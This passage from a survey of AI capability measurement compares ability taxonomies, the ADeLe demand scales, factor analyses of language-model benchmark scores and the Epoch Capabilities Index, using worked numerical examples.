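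The 14 domains overlap, and Fang and colleagues don't present them as separate. Papers covered theory of mind and social reasoning together about 31 times as often as chance would predict, though only 62 papers did so. Researchers may combine the two because they are closely related or because the same tests involve both. An evaluator who counted them as two abilities could be crediting a model twice for much the same ability.

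### Where the lists disagree

All three lists include reasoning, memory and perception, but they divide these differently:

| Ability | AGI definition (10) | DeepMind framework (10) | Fudan taxonomy (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | One domain | One faculty | One domain |
| Memory | Three domains | One faculty, with learning separate | One domain |
| Perception | Two domains, sight and hearing | One faculty | One domain |
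| Language | Reading and writing | No separate faculty | Two domains |
| Knowledge | One domain | Part of memory | No separate domain |
| Mathematics | One domain | No separate faculty | No separate domain |
| Planning | 1 point within reasoning | Part of executive functions | One domain |
| Social abilities | Mainly 2 points within reasoning | One faculty | At least two domains |
| Attention | No separate domain | One faculty | One domain |
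| Metacognition | No separate domain | One faculty | One domain |
| Speed | One domain | Measured separately | No separate domain |

DeepMind left speed off its list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas the AGI definition gives speed the same weight as mathematics.

Researchers who start from CHC theory also end up with different lists. Mo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CDT*, cut 82 narrow abilities to 16, then split one of those into three, making 18. They removed memory, which accounts for 30% of the AGI definition's total, because they thought it mattered less for models than for people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps only five domains and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability. A system with no physical skills but full marks for everything else could score 100% on the AGI definition but only 50% on that scale.

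Regrouping GPT-5's ten published scores shows how much these decisions matter. In this table, each merged category gets the arithmetic mean of its parts, and all categories then have equal weight:

| Categories | Number | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 57% | 0% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 8 | 47% | 0% |
| Three memory domains merged | 8 | 65% | 58% |
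| Three memory domains removed | 7 | 70% | 64% |

Each of these groupings is defensible. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics all depend heavily on schooling, and both other lists treat memory as one ability. Merging the memory domains raises the geometric mean from zero to 58% because it averages the zero for storage with the rest of memory. A strict way of combining scores can therefore reveal a gap only if the categories are fine enough to score that gap separately.

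### Do human categories fit machines?

Hendrycks and colleagues use human abilities because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have also had a long time to find tests that isolate one ability from another. And a company claiming to have built AGI can't change the list of abilities to suit its product, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the company could still adjust the weights or the testing conditions. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten abilities to fail at some things most people can do. This seems likely for work that people designed for other people.

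Researchers can apply human categories to models without believing that models think as people do. Fang and colleagues state that their layers do not describe how a model works or develops. Burnell and colleagues classify what a system can do and leave open how it does it.

The strongest reason for doubt is that psychologists found the abilities in CHC theory through factor analysis, which works on differences between people and so can't detect an ability that almost everyone has to the same degree. *Binet's Error* argues that the study of intelligence became preoccupied with how many abilities there are and neglected what makes one problem harder than another. Fang and colleagues note that models with strong results on difficult reasoning tests may still be unreliable at counting or at simple changes to a string of symbols. Adults differ little in these skills, so a list of abilities based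 on human differences could miss such failures.

Abilities that go together in people can occur separately in machines. GPT-5 scored 90% for general knowledge and zero for storing new information. A person who had never been able to store information would know almost nothing, but a model gets its knowledge from training and can know a lot without being able to add more. Wide knowledge is therefore a sign that a person can learn, but in GPT-5 it shows only that the training worked.

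The same test may measure different things in a person and a model, a problem of construct validity that adding more human tests wouldn't solve. Repeating a list of words strains a person's working memory because the words are no longer in view, whereas a language model still has them in its input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text. GPT-5 could handle much longer documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues credited that improvement partly to reading.

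Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may turn out not to matter for AI, and they expect AI systems to have some abilities that people lack. None of the three lists has a category for abilities people lack. Human categories are therefore more useful for finding gaps than for producing a total. For example, the zero for long-term memory storage drew attention to an ability that MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, with their self-contained questions, were not designed to test, but treating that gap as exactly one tenth of intelligence is harder to justify. Burnell and colleagues also warn that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system on the work it will do.

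## Annotated demand levels: describing tasks by what they require

Anyone who measures breadth with a list of tasks or mental abilities has to decide how to divide the list. Describing each test question by what it requires makes the number of tasks matter less. The most developed version of this approach is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which rates every question on 18 scales of difficulty. It builds on earlier attempts to define general ability without a fixed list of tasks.

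### Averaging over every possible task

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score that covers, in theory, every task a computer could simulate. They had collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and, as Dhar and colleagues recount, reduced them to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a chess opponent. The score for an agent π is

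Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every task. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing tasks, but they still had to choose the weights. That choice is arbitrary, because a program's length depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the reference machine that runs it. Simulating chess might take thousands of bits on one machine, but another machine could have chess built in and start it with a one-bit command. Chess would then carry at least half of the total weight, and Deep Blue could earn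 about half of the maximum score by playing only chess. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that this makes the measure entirely subjective.

### Generality as the shape of a curve

No real agent can succeed at everything, because its time and computing power are limited. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore define generality as comprehensive performance "up to a level of difficulty". They plot a system's success rate, ψ, against the difficulty of the tasks, h. The area under the curve is the system's capability, and generality is the inverse of the curve's spread. In Dhar and colleagues' version of the formulas,

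capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread² = ∫ (h − m)² ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 ÷ spread

where m is the average difficulty of the tasks the system passes. Three imaginary systems show how this works:

| System | Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% up to difficulty 3, then zero | 3 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 50% up to difficulty 6, then zero | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| C | 100% up to difficulty 1, then zero | 1 | 0.29 | 3.46 |

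A and B are equally capable, but A is twice as general. A either passes every task at a given difficulty level or fails them all, whereas B passes only half at each level and fails some very easy ones. C is weak but also general, since it can do every task up to its limit.

C's score is higher than A's only because this spread shrinks along with the area under the curve, so the formula does not fully separate generality from capability. Measuring the spread of the difficulty levels at which a system's success drops could fix this. A and C each drop once, so both would have a spread of zero and count as equally general. B loses half its success at difficulty 0 and the rest at 6, which still gives a spread of 3.

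The curve also looks the same for a specialist and an unreliable generalist. B might always pass half of the kinds of task and fail the rest, or it might pass every kind half of the time. A user could work around the first pattern by avoiding the kinds of task that B fails, but that wouldn't help with the second.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of difficulty function now matters a great deal. A jagged model fails at some things that people find easy, so its curve spreads out when difficulty is defined by what is hard for people. It would look more general on a scale based on what is hard for language models.

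### Can evaluation do without a task list?

Dhar and colleagues argue that generality is the only assumption evaluators need. They reject "stability", the idea that some fixed set of tasks represents ability, and "realism", the idea that intelligence is a real property that explains success. In their thought experiment, three engineers each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" but can't find one that meets the sports' conflicting needs.

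However, the first engineer also has a task list, which happens to be complete. Dhar and colleagues' average over a distribution of tasks likewise depends on someone choosing the tasks and their probabilities. They also present a theorem in which training on n tasks shrinks the guaranteed margin of error for future performance by a factor of about √n, so four times as many tasks would halve it. This applies only to new tasks from the same distribution.

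They also use "generality" for both this average and the inverse of the spread, which can give opposite results. If tasks are distributed evenly from difficulty 0 to 6, systems A and B both average 50% and C averages 17%. C is the least general of the three by the average and the most general by the inverse of the spread.

Their argument works against a permanent task list, since people's uses for models change. Their case against treating intelligence as one thing is also reasonable. Models that score higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, do not always rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. But performance could still depend on several underlying abilities, each needed for only some tasks.

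### Eighteen scales for each question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single measure of difficulty with 18 scales. Hernández-Orallo co-led the project, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, which the team adapted from research on people (including CHC theory), animals and machines. Five cover knowledge, and two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability.

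Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that describes the levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 or above (very high) and gives three example questions for each. These are the levels for a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

| Scale | Level |
|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 2 |
| Understanding text | 3 |
| Expressing ideas | 1 |
| Forming concepts and abstractions | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 |
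| Critical thinking | 2 |
| Knowing what one does and doesn't know | 1 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 |
| Working with quantities | 2 |
| Spatial and physical reasoning | 0 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences, such as mathematics | 2 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 |
| Knowledge of social sciences | 0 |
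| Atypicality (how unusual the question is) | 3 |
| Volume (how long it takes a competent person) | 2 |

According to its ratings, the question is hard mainly because it requires specialist medical knowledge, so a model that is excellent with numbers but has little of that knowledge will probably fail it.

Atypicality accounts for memorization, and volume accounts for questions that combine many easy steps. A model that gets each of ten simple sums right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, although the ten together need no more mathematical ability than one. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

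Zhou and colleagues wanted a given level to mean roughly the same difficulty on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. They based these figures partly on how many people reach each stage of education, and did not test the questions on large groups. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, lists better calibration against human populations as future work. Until that is done, it is uncertain whether level 4 in logic is as hard as level 4 in chemistry.

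### How a language model rated the questions

Zhou and colleagues took questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly from recent conference papers. The count of 63 has the usual problems of task counts. Fourteen of the tasks are subjects in one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which supplied about a third of the questions, while one medical task has only 14 questions. But the way questions are grouped into tasks does not directly affect the ability scores, because each question is rated individually.

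The researchers chose benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75%, and left out tasks that needed long answers or had several valid ones. They sampled up to 500 questions per task and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find faulty ones. A researcher checked 50 questions whose official answers GPT-4o had marked as surely wrong, and agreed with 32% of those judgments but was unsure about 62%. The screening may therefore have removed some sound but difficult questions. The final set had 16,108 questions.

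GPT-4o also did the rating. For each question and scale, it received the rubric and had to reason step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five of the paper's authors then rated a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three raters per question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels and took the majority view on the rest.

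The human raters' agreement before their discussion averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, and the lowest figure for any scale was 0.75. This is good evidence that people who know the rubrics can apply them consistently, but the team did not test whether outsiders could.

GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so its weaknesses could have distorted its ratings. But in the supplement to the Nature paper, Zhou and colleagues report almost no correlation between GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters and its wrong answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the human raters nearly as closely, at 0.83, and its ratings were about as useful for predicting success.

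### From a curve to an ability score

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, the newest from around the start of 2025. They plotted each model's success rate at levels 1 to 5 of each scale. A question counted towards a scale only if none of its other levels was higher. The medical question therefore counts towards knowledge of applied sciences, where it has a 5, and not towards logical reasoning, where it has a 3.

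A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If an evaluator repeated the 699 level 5 questions 500 times, the model's pass rate would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. For the same reason, dropping solved tasks distorts an ability score less than it distorts a pass rate.

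The ability score still depends on which abilities the questions combine. Most questions require several, so a level 4 science question may also need level 4 mathematics. Zhou and colleagues accept that questions with different combinations could shift the scores.

The choice of a 50% success rate also sets a competence bar. If two models both have an ability of 4, the one with a steeper curve might reach 80% success at level 3.3, and the one with a shallower curve only at level 2. They would look equal in an ability profile, although someone who needed reliable answers should prefer the model with the steeper curve.

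Scores above 5 are the least certain because the set has few very hard questions. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues added an imaginary data point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. The assumption is plausible, but it affects the strongest models' scores most. They propose adding a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, which would be needed to measure current frontier models.

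### What the profiles showed

The profiles separated the effects of size from those of training. Larger models scored much higher on knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is tentative because only about 300 questions counted towards that scale. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every scale.

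The same ratings show what a benchmark tests. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities the designers claimed to measure with those the team identified using ADeLe, and found no overlap in nine. This test is strict because a benchmark can require logic in every question and still fail if the questions are all about equally hard. The ratings also help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

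### Predicting success on new questions

If the scales capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical program, to predict from a question's 19 numbers whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text. One was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success, and the other was a random forest that used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

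The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a program gives a question the model gets right a higher probability of success than one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A model's average accuracy also scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

| Questions to predict | 19 numbers | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
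|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks the scales did no better than the fine-tuned model, but training took 4 seconds on a laptop processor instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, their probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

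An AUROC of 0.747 means that, given one future success and one future failure, the predictor can tell which is which about three times in four. That is good enough to help decide which model should handle a question, but too low to rely on where mistakes are dangerous. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, was 0.710. Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but this seems to misread GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks.

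### Do the 18 scales bring back the counting problem?

Zhou and colleagues could have chosen a different number of scales. They split metacognition into three, for instance, and could have left it as one. In the supplement, they repeated the predictions with fewer numbers:

| Numbers used for each question | Familiar tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader ones | 0.825 | 0.745 |
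| The 6 most useful | 0.811 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.699 |

On new benchmarks, predictions based on six ratings were almost as good as those based on 19. Predictions based on a single rating of how hard a question seemed were slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama model's. The number of scales therefore matters little for prediction.

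It matters much more if someone uses the scales to calculate breadth. A model that reaches level 4 on everything except the five knowledge scales passes 13 of the 18 scales, a breadth of 72%. If the evaluator merges the scales into the ten broad ones, with knowledge as a single scale, the same model passes nine of ten, or 90%. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing the whole profile without a total.

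The content of the scales matters even for prediction. Zhou and colleagues also tried Bloom's taxonomy, a set of six levels that teachers use to classify learning goals, and its AUROC on familiar tasks was only 0.659. The ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of scales is "not that relevant" if researchers then check which ones predict success, but that check can't identify a useful scale that nobody included.

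There are good reasons to keep more scales than prediction requires. The most useful scales differ between families of models, so a short list chosen for one family might work poorly for another. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* adds that the finer scales give better explanations and cost little to apply. It also predicts that the number will grow as the team adds scales for planning, robots and other systems. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) already applies the rubrics to models' propensities, meaning what they tend to do rather than what they can do.

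The post also states that the method assumes universal mental abilities exist and existing research covers them well. None of the 18 scales covers remembering something from an earlier conversation, the ability for which GPT-5 scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. A model could therefore score high on every scale and still lack this ability.

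## Factor analysis: how many separate abilities benchmark scores reveal

Zhou and colleagues chose their 18 scales in advance. Other researchers start from a table of benchmark results and work out how many separate abilities would explain the scores. They treat each language model like a person taking a set of tests, and use the statistical methods that psychologists developed to identify human abilities. Since 2023, their answers have ranged from one ability to eight.

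### From a table of scores to a few dimensions

The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Suppose it has three benchmarks, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.8. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Principal component analysis then takes four steps:

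1. Subtract each test's average from its scores and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Every test now has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the three tests have a total variance of 3.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component.
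4. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first component, and continue until there are as many components as tests.

The variance of a component is its eigenvalue. In the example, the first component gives every test the same weight, 1/√3, and its variance is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) ÷ 3 = 2.6

The other two components contrast the tests with one another, and each has a variance of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The first component therefore accounts for 2.6 ÷ 3, or 87%, of the total variance. A researcher could replace the three scores with a single score on that component and lose only 13% of the variance.

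The effective number of dimensions combines the eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, into one figure:

d = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² ÷ (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Here it is 9 ÷ 6.84, or about 1.3. If the tests were uncorrelated, each eigenvalue would be 1 and the result would be 3.

Principal components summarize all the variation in the scores, including the quirks and errors of each test. Factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one. With a single factor, it assumes that

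score = loading × factor + specific part

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. A loading of 0.89 on all three tests reproduces the example's correlations, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. The factor then explains 80% of each test's variance and 100% of their shared variance. The importance of the table's largest dimension can therefore be reported as 87%, 80% or 100%, so percentages from different studies are often not comparable.

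### Deciding how many to keep

The calculation always produces as many components as there are tests, so researchers need a rule for discarding the small ones. Kaiser's rule keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1, which means they carry more variance than a single test. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, is usually stricter. Researchers generate many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, and keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding random ones. Others keep enough components to reach a chosen share of the variance, or use a formula such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances closeness of fit against complexity.

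These rules can disagree about the same data. Zhu took scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, as it stood on 6 July 2026. Ninety-six configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79.4% of the total, and the second was 0.91. The thresholds from random tables were 1.79 for the first and 1.57 for the second, so parallel analysis keeps one component, as does Kaiser's rule. A target of 85% of the variance requires two components, which together explain 87%. Selecting by BIC gives four factors.

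### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's alternative

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even quite different ones. He attributed this to a single general intelligence, which he called *g* and imagined as a kind of mental energy. The first component usually explains 40–60% of the variance in human tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). General factors from independently designed sets of tests have correlations above 0.95, so the general factor does not depend on one particular set. It also predicts job performance and educational attainment.

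Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that such correlations could arise without any general ability, because different tests might draw on many of the same small mental processes. If each test uses a random 80 of 100 independent processes, any two tests will share about 64. This gives a correlation of 64 ÷ 80, or 0.8, as in the worked example. Factor analysis would find one dominant factor, even though the tests draw on 100 independent processes.

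A general factor is a reliable summary of test scores, but it doesn't show what produced them. In language models, it could arise because most models share the same basic design and learn from much of the same web text, because developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks, or because newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

### One factor, three, five or eight

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis by Ryan Kearns, they analysed 29 models' scores on 34 tasks from HELM, though Zhu counts 27 tasks. They kept three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most shared variance (33%) and had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning, so the three factors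 were not independent. The statistical fit was below the usual standard in social science, which the team attributed to the small number of models.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed a larger sample. They took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of mostly downloadable models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers assign tests to abilities in advance and then check whether the scores fit. Scores on the 12 tests fit a structure with one general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for literacy and specialist knowledge. They did not fit the groupings drawn from CHC theory. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what the models showed achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence that the models could reason about new problems.

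Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors:

- everyday language
- fine distinctions of meaning
- long documents
- truthful instruction-following
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgement
- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

The groups do not match the usual labels. For example, two tests from the GLUE collection, one on spotting paraphrases and one on whether a sentence answers a question, belong to different factors. All eight factors reappeared when the team removed 30% of the models at random, but some are weak. The highest loading on the social and ethical factor is 0.38, so it explains only about 14% of the variance in the test it fits best. Maimon and colleagues do not present eight as the only correct number of factors.

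Kearns used far more models, 4,395 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 19 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Parallel analysis supported five factors, the largest of which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that the apparent general ability was mainly a proxy for size. The evidence for that is mixed, because much of the correlation between tasks remained after the effect of size was removed from every task. The average fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

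Kearns also fitted a model that adjusted for size and converted the scores to a logit scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom. The largest factor's share fell from 72% to 41%, but the conversion alone also produced a share of 41%. The fall therefore came from the change of scale and is not evidence that size explains the general factor.

The most recent of the larger samples comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance.

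| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell (2023) | 29 | 27 or 34 | 3 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller | 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Not stated |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% of total variance |
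| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total variance |

### Why the counts differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a target of 85% of the variance, which tends to keep more factors than parallel analysis does. They also assumed that their factors were uncorrelated. Zhu warns that this assumption spreads a strong general factor across several factors, so that none looks dominant. Sample size also affects parallel analysis. With thousands of models, random tables have almost equal eigenvalues, so even a minor factor can be kept. With 96 models, a second component needs an eigenvalue of 1.57, where 1 is the variance of a single test.

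Transforming the scores can raise or lower the largest factor's share. The logit scale cut it from 72% to 41% in Kearns's data, but raised it from 74.5% to 91.8% of shared variance in Zhu's. Combining different settings of the same model also had a large effect, and the share rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only the best configuration of each model.

Near-duplicate benchmarks can make one dimension look more important than it is. Two uncorrelated tests each carry 50% of the variance. If a researcher adds two exact copies of one of them, the first component's share rises to 75%, even though the models' abilities are the same. Real benchmark collections contain milder overlap. Maimon and colleagues' everyday-language factor includes two tests of whether a film review is positive, and they found that both were largely predictable from the other tasks. Zhu's 12 benchmarks include two versions of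 Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

Release date also has a strong influence, because a sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It cautions that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose models span many years. If each test in the worked example also had a correlation of 0.8 with release date, removing the effect of date would cut the correlations between tests from 0.8 to 0.44 and the first component's share from 87% to 63%.

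Zhu applied this adjustment to real scores. Release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor, and removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share of shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Whether to remove the trend at all is also debatable, because it partly reflects real progress by developers, which the adjustment discards along with any coincidence of timing.

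### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and divided them into four periods. For the models with scores on all of MMLU, two mathematics tests and a programming test, he calculated how much of the variance the first component carried:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
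| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that laboratories at first all trained ever larger models on more text, so every ability rose together, and that they then began to specialize, with some training models to reason at length before answering. On a five-test version that added graduate-level science questions, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, and the effective number of dimensions rose from about 1.2 to 1.6.

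The 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer presents it as descriptive. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period to remove any real pattern, the first component still reached 64% about one time in 20. Chance would produce such a figure more often with four models, so it is weak evidence. The fall from 92% to 77% is based on seven models in each period, and Zhu, using 96 models, could not distinguish a similar drop from zero. No second component passed parallel analysis in any sample large enough for the test.

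Saturation could produce the same decline without any specialization. By late 2024, the best models scored close to the maximum on several of these tests. When all the scores are in the nineties, small errors determine which model comes first, and correlations fall. Krakauer's account is plausible, but testing it would require a larger sample of recent models and harder benchmarks.

### When two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

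Zhu asked whether four benchmarks of work-like tasks, including GDPval's professional assignments, measured anything that academic tests did not, which is a question of construct validity. One of Zhu's two tests, the structural one, was whether the four formed a separate factor. They did not, since parallel analysis kept only one factor for all 12 benchmarks.

The predictive test hid one of the four benchmarks at a time and estimated its scores from the other 11. An average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors extracted from the same 11 explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average. The 12 benchmarks therefore contain some information that a single score misses, but that information isn't specific to work-like tasks.

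Both results can be right, because parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it explains a large amount of variance, while a much smaller pattern can improve a prediction. A finding of "one factor" therefore means that any others were too small to detect in that sample. The predictive result also has a weakness, because it held for linear methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees. The linear methods were more accurate, so they deserve more weight. Each work benchmark was predicted with the other three available, so hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

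### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a single dimension as its starting point and uses it to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

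score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. A computer adjusts the values of C, D and the slope α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to compare the two, much as two chess players who never met can be compared through their games against a shared opponent. Only the differences between C and D matter, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

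The analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. It estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

For convenience, Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of a model's time horizon. A time horizon, as the research group METR uses the term, is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take people. By that rule of thumb, the 20-point gap between the two models amounts to four doublings, or tasks about 16 times as long.

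Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and chose it for simplicity. It works well for most benchmarks. On those with more than 25 scores, predictions based on it explained an average of 71% of the variation. But some errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

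Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. The first component explained about half of the variance, well below Zhu's 79.4%, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included video and a factory-building game. The second component was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and other tasks with many steps, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The exact percentages are uncertain because Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, but the pattern matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming agents.

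A single index hides differences in what models do well. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, meaning that it does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Another model could reach 155 by being stronger at programming. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model may get a low general score despite being excellent in its own field.

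### From a general factor to breadth

It is tempting to treat a strong general factor as evidence that language models are broad. The inference fails because the analysis discards the level of the scores in its first step, when it subtracts each test's average. Here are two imaginary groups of four models:

| Model | Group A: translation | Group A: sums | Group A: sorting | Group B: translation | Group B: sums | Group B: sorting |
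|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 95 | 91 | 91 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 91 | 95 | 91 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 91 | 91 | 95 |
| *First component* | *100%* | | | *33%* | | |
| *Breadth at a bar of 70* | *0%* | | | *100%* | | |

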